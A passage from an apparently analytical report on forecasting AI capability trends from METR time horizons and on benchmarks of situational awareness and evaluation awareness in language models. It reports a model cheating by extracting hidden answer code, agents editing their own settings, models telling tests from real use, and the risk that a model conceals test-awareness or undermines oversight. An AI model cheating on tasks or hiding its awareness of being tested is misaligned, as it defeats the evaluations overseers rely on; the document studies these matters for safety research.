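|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows no change partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models.

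In the second row, the new estimate is just inside the old interval. This is weaker evidence that the estimate is stable than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same in both versions. A modest change to the task set shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

These differences matter a lot for forecasts, because horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, 7-fold if they double every 131 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

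For example, the earlier task collection could measure horizons reliably up to 16 hours, and a month of full-time work is 167 hours. Growing from 16 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That is about 443 days if the horizon doubles every 131 days and 663 days if it doubles every 196 days. If a model reached 16 hours in April 2026, the first one-month horizon would follow in about July 2027 on the faster trend and February 2028 on the slower one.

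*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) studies whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it. It repeats METR's fit with models released up to April 2026, leaving out horizons above 16 hours. The resulting doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154, so several months of new models hardly changed METR's estimate.

Their trend since 2023 reaches a one-month horizon in September 2027, and their trend since 2019 does so in November 2028. Both dates are later than those in the example because a fitted line starts from the average path of past models, not from the latest model. The difference is larger for the trend since 2019 because recent models are well above that line.

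### Four trajectories that fit equally well

A doubling time holds in the future only if growth stays exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Moss tested more flexible alternatives in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitting an item response model to the Time Horizon 1.1 data with four different formulas for how ability changes with release date. The formulas predicted left-out results about equally well but gave very different future dates. The table shows average dates at 50% success, with 95% intervals.

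| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

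Moss included 125 years because some forecasters use it as the threshold for fully automated coding. The one-month dates probably refer to a calendar month of about 730 hours, because with Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a horizon of about five hours in late 2025 would reach 167 hours by autumn 2027, a year earlier than the table's date for exponential growth.

The three growing trajectories reach the one-month threshold up to ten months apart and the 125-year threshold more than two and a half years apart. For thresholds a few doublings away, the choice of curve matters about as much as the choice between METR's doubling times, and for more distant thresholds it matters much more.

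Moss's data contain some information about the shape of the trend. A power law can describe growth that is slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured faster growth. But when Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, the data hardly changed the initial guess about that date.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that only the exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models, and the four formulas still fitted about equally well, but the combined data had a visible bend that no single smooth trend described well.

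### A sigmoid with its turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, concluded from METR's data that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, σ is the logistic function, and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and timing. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

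#### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

METR fitted its trend by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models.

Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of one minute for GPT-2, whose actual horizon was about two seconds. The prediction is 30 times too high, but its squared error in minutes is only about 0.9. If the same curve is 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, the error is about 17 minutes and its square is about 300. On a log scale, the squared error for GPT-2 is instead more than a thousand times as large as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

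A fit in minutes therefore depends on the half-dozen models with horizons above 30 minutes, and a curve with three parameters can follow so few points closely. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes respectively. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise this kind of error.

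METR's measurements are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and the newest ones are the least certain, so squared error in minutes gives the most weight to the noisiest points. Measuring error in minutes might still be reasonable for someone who cares only about the newest models and wants to give them more weight.

#### The ceiling

At the inflection point of a sigmoid, σ equals one half, so the horizon is half the ceiling. The June 2025 inflection point lies between the releases of o3 in April, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 in July, with a horizon of 109 minutes. If the curve passes between these values, its ceiling is between 188 and 218 minutes.

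Before Ge and colleagues' preprint appeared in February 2026, METR had already measured a horizon above the ceiling, 289 minutes on the original tasks, for Claude Opus 4.5, which the preprint did not include. The confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone didn't rule out the ceiling. Later results are much harder to reconcile with it. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Malo and colleagues give 17.4 hours as the longest estimate, for a model released in April.

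These later horizons come from Time Horizon 1.1, on which o3 and GPT-5 scored 29% and 55% higher than on the original tasks. Even a ceiling 50% higher, at about five hours, would be far too low. Ge and colleagues also suggested that growth might be linear. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose by about 11 minutes a month. At that rate, it would have been less than four hours by April 2026.

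This sigmoid has therefore failed, but the result does not rule out one with a higher ceiling. A sigmoid that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling is below its initial exponential by the same fraction. At 5% of the ceiling, with just over four doublings left, the gap is only 5%. Even at the inflection point, the two curves differ by only a factor of two, which is about the usual uncertainty in a single horizon. METR does not fit a logistic curve for a related reason. As long as growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

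#### Growth in separate waves

In their second argument, which does not depend on the June 2025 date, Ge and colleagues propose that capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for training it to reason. As the first levels off, the second keeps capability growing. They prove that a product of such staggered sigmoids can grow exponentially for a long time before leveling off.

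On this account, the trend lasts only as long as developers keep finding advances as large as reasoning. METR's data is consistent with this, since past horizons show only that new advances arrived in time, not that they will keep doing so.

The two-part model is easier to test. It puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. But progress shows no sign of levelling off in METR's November 2026 update, where GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reportedly finished tasks that take people a working week. The update is an imperfect test of the model because its tasks are new and most of their lengths are estimated.

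### Why the slope changed in 2024

The doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 but only 89 for those since 2024. If models really began to improve faster, forecasters should probably use the recent rate. If the change comes from how METR measures them, the faster rate might not continue when the tasks change again.

Lewis suggests that the change comes from the boundary between two parts of METR's task collection. The SWAA questions, which take people at most 30 seconds, make up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks. On a plot of overall score against release date, progress speeds up at a score of about 25%, the point where models have solved the SWAA questions and begin to solve HCAST tasks.

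This could happen without any change in how fast models improve if HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA does. There is good reason to expect that it does. If a longer task consists of 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54%. A two-point improvement on single steps therefore produces an 18-point improvement on the longer tasks.

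As further evidence, Lewis notes that the trend in the 2025 study was steeper with HCAST tasks alone. A difference in sharpness would also help explain why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when Barry changed its failures on short tasks to successes. Lewis thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index may have sped up in 2024 for a similar reason, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared just as developers began to train models to reason. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration.

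However, the dates don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, well past the longest SWAA question. We can compare growth before and after o1, using horizons from the original tasks:

| Period | Growth in the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 5.4 to 39 minutes | 222 days |
| o1 to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 39 to 289 minutes | 123 days |

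All these horizons are in the range HCAST covers, so a join at 30 seconds can't easily explain why they grew nearly twice as fast in the second period. The comparison is rough, because it uses only three models and the horizon estimate for the last one has a very wide confidence interval. It also doesn't completely rule out an effect from SWAA, since METR fits each model's curve to all its tasks, including the SWAA questions.

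A check in the comments on *How to game the METR plot* also counts slightly against Lewis. Models' average success rate falls by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of task length with SWAA included, and by 7.6 points without it. If HCAST were much sharper than SWAA, removing SWAA should have changed this rate of decline more. But these figures are averages over many models, so they are only indirect evidence about how well the tasks separate one model from another.

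Training models to reason fits the dates better, since OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The join may have exaggerated the change, but it probably didn't create the whole acceleration. Recent growth rates also depend on the choice of tasks, as the effect of the new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 shows.

### Fourteen tasks in 2025

*How to game the METR plot* makes a stronger case against the recent trend than against the logistic formula. For most of 2025, the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, and the original collection had only 14 tasks in that range. The essay objects to using so few tasks to draw large conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive, where to invest or which research to prioritise.

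According to the HCAST paper, many of its tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. AI companies have commercial reasons to train on both, so a company could raise its model's horizon without trying to and without improving much at other work.

In the essay's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such material for safety reasons. If so, the estimate partly reflected a decision about one dangerous skill.

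If 14 tasks cover the two doublings of the horizon from one hour to four, each extra success lengthens the horizon by very roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. At 131 days per doubling, one extra success would put a model about 19 days further along the trend. Four would put it two and a half months ahead, which matters when comparing two models released in the same season.

METR researchers accepted part of the criticism. One researcher who co-wrote the 2025 study replied that the number and mix of tasks are among the main reasons people overrate or misread the time horizon. Other commenters defended the trend. One pointed out that it rests on six years of models and on similar results from other datasets, not only on these tasks. Another found that changing a horizon by 75% to 150% makes little difference on a logarithmic plot covering those six years.

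Another commenter replied that the six-year trend is weak evidence about the last two years, because the AI industry has changed so much. This is a fair point. The range from one to four hours covers only two of the roughly 13 doublings since GPT-2, so the 14 tasks have little effect on the 196-day estimate. But they have a large effect on estimates that start in 2024, and forecasters who expect rapid progress rely on those estimates.

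### Forecasts and their outcomes

Fitting a curve to past data is easier than predicting new data. Researchers have published several dated forecasts that we can now at least partly check.

#### METR's long-run line

METR's central forecast puts a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Counting back from there at 207 days per doubling gives horizons of 2.6 hours for February 2026 and 3.3 hours for April. The longest measured horizons were about 12 and 17.4 hours respectively, roughly five times as long. METR's trend line doesn't reach 12 hours until about May 2027.

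Measurement error doesn't explain the gap. METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to under eight hours, which is still almost three times the prediction. Kwa and colleagues had said growth might already be speeding up, but their central forecast used the slower long-run rate.

#### A test on models left out of the fit

Malo and colleagues ran a more systematic test, fitting a trend only to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

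If each model were equally likely to fall above or below the line, independently of the others, the chance of all eight landing above it would be 1 in 256. That figure overstates the evidence because the models attempted largely the same tasks. If the harder tasks happened to suit recent models, all eight would score too high together. Malo and colleagues mention the mix of tasks and the selection of models as possible causes.

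The test also shows that starting the fit later doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The models from 2023 and 2024 cover the slow period after GPT-4 but little of the rapid growth that followed o1, so a trend fitted in early 2025 could hardly have captured the change.

#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year, allowing for uncertainty about the growth rate. According to a March post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the longest horizon at the time of the forecast was about five hours, for Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

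Only weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, half her median forecast for December. She then guessed that the best horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She based this partly on the new estimate and partly on agents' success at very well-specified projects such as the C compiler. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein urged caution about the latest results, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

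Her January forecast now looks better than it did in March. If the reports of a working week in METR's November update describe a 50% horizon, the best models are at about 40 hours, which is at her original 80th percentile and well below 100 hours. The trend since 2023 comes close to this figure. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, its doubling time of 131 days gives about 45 hours at the end of 2026, while a doubling time of 196 days gives 22 hours.

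This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for the faster trend. The November horizons come from a different collection of tasks, so comparing them with the older ones assumes that an hour is equivalent in both. Models newer than GPT-6 Astra have also come out.

#### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted percentage scores on fixed benchmarks. They first fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores.

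They tested this method on 38 older models by repeatedly fitting it to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Using an intermediate measure of general ability therefore helped, although some test periods were only two months long.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and models running in the paper's own simple scaffold would score 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's typical error. Public scores can't be used to check the second forecast, because other developers use more elaborate scaffolds.

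Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method did not allow for models that reason at length before answering. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was not too low, although time-horizon forecasts from the same period were far too low. One reason may be that a score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 87% can be at most 13 points too low, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit.

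A good score forecast soon stops being useful, because a benchmark has little left to measure once scores are high. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% in about March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

They also predicted an average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the expert baseline. This forecast is harder to check because METR now reports success rates on these problems instead of average scores. Those rates rose steeply around the forecast date, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

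#### A horizon that depends on how METR counts cheating

Checking a forecast requires a reliable measurement of the outcome, and reliable measurements became harder to get during 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

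The two figures differ by about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR also calculated a third figure without the attempts that involved cheating. R&D World reports that this gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Forecasters who had predicted either 12 or 70 hours for mid-2026 could count GPT-5.6 Sol as a success. Counting cheating as failure made little difference while models rarely cheated. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested, and it believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

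#### How much the record supports

METR published its first projection in March 2025, so nobody has yet been able to check a time-horizon forecast made more than two years in advance. Directly comparable horizons are available only for models released through April 2026, when the horizons reached the limit of what the task collection could measure.

METR's long-run line, the test by Malo and colleagues and Cotra's January forecast all missed the rapid growth between early 2025 and early 2026. But they use many of the same models and tasks, so their misses are closer to one observation of a faster trend than to three independent ones.

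In this period, forecasters who expected horizons to keep growing exponentially were much closer than those who expected them to level off at three hours, and their main mistake was choosing too slow a rate. For forecasts about a year ahead, the trend since 2023 has the best support so far, with an error of a factor of two or more in either direction. An error that large moves the predicted date for reaching a one-month horizon by at least four months. For horizons of many years, forecasters must also choose among trajectories that nobody can yet tell apart.

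## Tests that score situational awareness

Several tests of situational awareness have right answers, as METR's tasks do. In some, researchers ask a model questions about itself. In others, they give it a job it can finish only by noticing something about its own set-up, or show it transcripts and ask which come from tests. All these tests can rank models, but projecting the scores requires the time horizon's four properties: an anchored unit, headroom, a smooth success curve and a steady growth rate.

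### Questions about the model itself

According to *Taken out of context* (2023), models could acquire situational awareness from ordinary training data, which include papers, code and social-media posts about how developers train and test language models. The paper argues that researchers need to predict when this will happen. To study a building block of situational awareness, the researchers trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then checked whether the models could act on those descriptions without having seen any examples.

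*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* tests the ability more directly, in two parts. Models judge how they can and can't influence the world, and whether a piece of text probably comes from training, testing or real use. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Scores rose when models were told in the prompt that they were language models, so the test partly measured whether a model would use that fact without a reminder.

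Laine, Chughtai and colleagues turned this into the first broad benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), in 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *SAD* page, it has 16 tasks in seven categories and more than 12,000 questions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the main types of task, in which models have to report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the context they are in, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Such an instruction might require one answer from a language model and another from a person. Most questions are multiple-choice, and the score is the percentage of right answers.

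The newest scores are for SAD-mini, a subset of five tasks that costs less to run. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* page lists SAD-mini scores for 23 models, six of which had the highest score on the list when they came out:

| Model | Release date | SAD-mini score |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci 002 | November 2022 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 67% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75% |
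| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 85% |

When Laine and colleagues published SAD, the best models got about a third of these questions wrong. Opus 4.5 gets 15% wrong, and it is a year old, so newer models may well do better. Even the weakest models on the list score about 40%, partly because guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions. The test can therefore separate models only within a range of about 60 points, and Opus 4.5 is already three quarters of the way up that range.

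A straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 rises about 10 points a year and reaches 100% in June 2027. The share of wrong answers fell from 39% to 15% over the same period, which is one halving every 21 months. If it keeps halving at that rate, the score in June 2027 will be 92%. Both curves pass within four points of the three records between those two models, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other. It also isn't clear what a developer should do with either forecast, because a score of 92% doesn't correspond to any particular thing that a model can do.

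SAD scores follow general ability only loosely. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 56%, less than GPT-4 had scored a year and a half earlier. Training models to chat lowered the score of the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 by eight points and raised the score of the middle-sized version by seven. Some of the gains from one record-holder to the next may therefore come from how companies train their models to talk about themselves, and that training could change with the next release.

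Some of the answers scored as correct may also be out of date. In 2023, a language model that could only write text had few ways of affecting the world directly, but many models now run programs and send messages. If the answer key for a question about influence hasn't changed, a model that describes its situation accurately could lose marks.

SAD has no outside measure of difficulty, such as the time humans take, against which to plot models' success. Researchers could estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, as Ho and colleagues did for whole benchmarks, but only if many models had answered the same questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page compiles answers from 24 models to 191,727 items, far more than 12,000, probably because it counts different versions of a question separately. Only 11% of the possible model-item pairs have an answer, which is between two and three models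 per item on average. That is very little data for estimating which items are hard, and it can't show whether success falls smoothly as difficulty rises.

### Jobs that require a model to notice its own set-up

A model could know every fact about itself in SAD and still fail to use that knowledge while working. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with eleven challenges in which a model works as an agent on a computer. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one challenge, "max tokens", in which the agent's settings let it write only a little text at a time but its task requires a longer output. The agent must notice the limit, realise that it can edit its own settings, and do so. Many of the other challenges also require the agent to discover that it can do more than its instructions mention.

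The suite is part of a safety argument. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model would need at least basic situational awareness and a very high level of stealth to cause severe harm by covertly sabotaging code, research or decisions. A model that fails the challenges probably lacks one of these requirements. The suite therefore needs to detect only basic awareness, and did not need the much harder challenges that a forecaster would want in order to measure improvement in later models.

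Google DeepMind gives each challenge a normalised score, and a model has to do well consistently for the challenge to count as solved. But in its cybersecurity tests, one success in any number of attempts is enough. Later Gemini models have taken the same eleven challenges, but under different conditions. The table draws on the Gemini 3 Pro report and two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Deep Think is a mode in which the model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel.

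| Model | Published | Situational awareness | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 3 of 11 solved | Preliminary version of Deep Think |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 of 11 solved | Similar earlier version of the model; 50 attempts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No total given; almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently | Deep Think mode |

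The count of solved challenges is a poor unit. It can stay the same while a model improves. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro made notable gains on two challenges, but the total was still three. The count is also imprecise. If the eleven challenges were a random sample of all such challenges, 3 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 61%. Making fifty attempts at each challenge doesn't narrow this range much, because it measures the model's success only on those eleven.

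The February 2026 result shows how quickly a test can run out of unsolved challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges, including "Max tokens". Earlier models had solved three others, so Gemini models have now solved at least six of the eleven, leaving at most five. Deep Think mode alone doesn't explain the jump, since Gemini 2.5 also had it and failed to solve these challenges consistently.

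It also suggests that success on a single challenge can go from unreliable to almost certain between one model and the next. A large suite of such challenges could still have a smooth success curve, as METR's tasks do. But with only eleven, each challenge accounts for nine percentage points of the score, and nobody has placed them on a common scale of difficulty. Google DeepMind has at least one step of such a scale, an easier version of "max tokens" in which the prompt tells the agent that it must edit its settings. Versions with fewer and fewer hints could show how success falls, although the reported results don't include the easier version.

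Greater situational awareness could even lower the score. In a challenge with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro considered fixing it but reasoned that a strange tool in such an environment might be there for a purpose. This knowledge of how tests usually work is itself a kind of situational awareness, and it gave the model a reason to leave the calculator alone. Google DeepMind looked for deliberate underperformance by Gemini 3 Pro and found none.

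TakeoverBench chose SAD over these challenges for tracking progress because eleven tasks are too few to measure gradual change. The small number of models tested is as much of a problem. The table has three rows from six months, and two have the same total while the third has no total, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Google DeepMind also doesn't run a new assessment for every release. For audio models published in August 2026, it referred to its assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026).

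In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind also put measuring the newest model accurately ahead of consistency over time. It gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts, longer runs and better tools than earlier models, and accepted that this prevented a strict comparison. That is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but a forecaster needs the old models tested again under the new conditions.

#### A threshold instead of a trend

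Google DeepMind uses such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability level defined in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tracked capability level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness" to the framework. A model without additional safeguards reaches this level if it can discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

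The definition is almost the same as that of "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", which Google DeepMind used in 2025 to judge the results of the eleven challenges. The category changed from a critical capability level, the framework's term for abilities that could lead to severe harm, to a tracked capability level, a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm. Tracked capability levels call for a proportionate response. When a model reaches the new level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

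Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked capability level, but the level has no unit for measuring that distance. Three successive findings of "not reached" would therefore be consistent either with no progress or with the next release reaching the level.

The wording also complicates forecasting, because a model reaches the level when Google DeepMind can no longer rule something out, which depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on the model. If a new model solved all eleven challenges, Google DeepMind could no longer use them to show that the model's situational awareness was too weak to pose the danger, whether it had barely passed them or could have passed much harder ones. A better test might then rule the danger out again without any change in the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses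 that model against tracked and critical capability levels separately, in a chapter on loss of control.

### Telling tests from real use

The ability to tell tests from real use is the part of situational awareness that matters most for safety testing. It is also the easiest to score, because researchers know which transcripts came from tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to decide whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and presents a successor to the test.

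The best model in the 2025 study had an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In agentic settings, where the model in the transcript uses tools to carry out a task, the AUC was as high as 0.95.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that the models' judgements in this study correlated strongly with people's. The study also identified features that reveal a test, such as vocabulary typical of tests, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation. So the models may have relied largely on clues that a person can also see. Developers could remove many of these clues, which would lower a model's AUC without making the model less aware.

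#### What the newer scores show

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The test transcripts cover many of the benchmarks that companies now report when they release a model, and the real ones include coding sessions that users chose to publish. Each model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation seems to serve a practical purpose or to measure the model's performance. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test.

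Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test could make it more suspicious of every transcript. Li and colleagues use the AUC because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so a uniform rise in suspicion doesn't change it. But the AUC does change if the question makes ambiguous real transcripts look more suspicious than obvious tests.

The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest, following Li and colleagues' order. The last column converts each AUC into the distance between the average test transcript and the average real one, in standard deviations of the model's suspicion. The formula is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of transcript.

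| Company | AUC | Separation d |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 | 1.0, 1.7, 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 | 1.0, 1.6 |

Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

The newest model from each company did best, which is weak evidence of a rising trend. Anthropic's first model in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5, is from its line of small models, and its last, Claude Opus 4.6, is from a line of large ones, so much of the increase could come from size. Google's figures are a fairer comparison because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong to the same line, but two points can't show whether a trend is straight. With this number of transcripts, random error is about 0.02 in either direction, so the last step in Anthropic's row is too small to distinguish from noise.

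We also can't measure progress by comparing the 0.89 of 2026 with the 0.83 of 2025. The two tests use different transcripts and questions, so a model could score higher on one than the other without any change in its ability.

Headroom depends on which column we read. An AUC of 0.89 is 0.11 below the ceiling, but the separation has no ceiling. A rise in AUC from 0.89 to 0.99 would increase the separation by about 1.6 standard deviations, about as much as the whole distance from guessing to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversion has the same weakness as the ability scales of measurement theory, since its equal steps depend on the assumed curve. The normal distribution assumed here is only a rough fit, because a score based on five yes-or-no answers can take only six values. The separation is also relative to a particular pool of transcripts, so it has no meaning outside the test.

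#### Who wrote the transcripts, and which questions to ask

Li and colleagues found that two choices by the researchers can change the scores by as much as the difference between models. The first is which model produced the transcripts being judged. To study it, they had six models judge real-use transcripts that the same six models had produced. Since none of the transcripts came from tests, it shouldn't have mattered which model produced them. But every judge found the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which model produced the transcript explained 11.25% of the total variation in scores.

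A researcher who collects mostly Claude sessions as examples of real use will therefore make every judge look better at spotting tests. The mix of sessions can also change which judge scores highest. The problem would be worse over several years because the models people use keep changing. If newer models wrote in a more or less test-like style, the AUC would drift even for an unchanged judge. Li and colleagues tried using the judge's own model to regenerate up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the effect remained. They recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and offer a small statistical correction for cases where none exist.

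The second choice is which questions to ask each model. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues tested nearly 22,000 combinations, every set of up to five questions from a list of 20, to find the one that worked best for each model on a sample of transcripts. On transcripts outside the sample, this raised the AUC by up to 0.08 compared with the fixed set, which is more than the total increase of 0.05 across the three OpenAI models.

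The wording of the question could reverse GPT-5.4's answer. On two benchmarks made from realistic work, the model almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers make sense, because someone fixing a real software bug has a practical motive even if a benchmark builder later copied the bug into a test. "Recognises a test" therefore does not mean the same thing for every question.

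This disagreement also makes it hard to order transcripts by difficulty. Li and colleagues measured how detectable each benchmark is, which could serve as a difficulty scale. But on GDPval, which consists of economically valuable professional tasks, GPT-5.4's judgements often relied on the practical nature of the work, while those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro relied more on explicit signs of a test. The same transcript can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another. As with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, changing the spacing of the scale can't fix a difference in order. Researchers have shown that agentic tests are easier to recognise than chats, but they have not yet shown that success falls smoothly as difficulty rises, on any measure of difficulty.

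This test also differs from METR's in that Li and colleagues treat its scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet tested. A model that exploits its knowledge of tests could benefit from hiding that knowledge here, and the resulting low score would look exactly like a lack of ability. Methods that read a model's internal activity don't rely on its answers, but they require access that companies rarely give to outsiders.

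### When the questions depend on the model

METR can give the same task to GPT-2, to a model released this week and to a person. Tests of self-knowledge often don't allow this, because their questions are about the model being tested. "Which company trained you?" has a different right answer for Claude than for Gemini. To test whether a model recognises its own writing, researchers need text by that model, so the problem changes with each release and perhaps gets harder. A person can answer such questions only by pretending to be the model.

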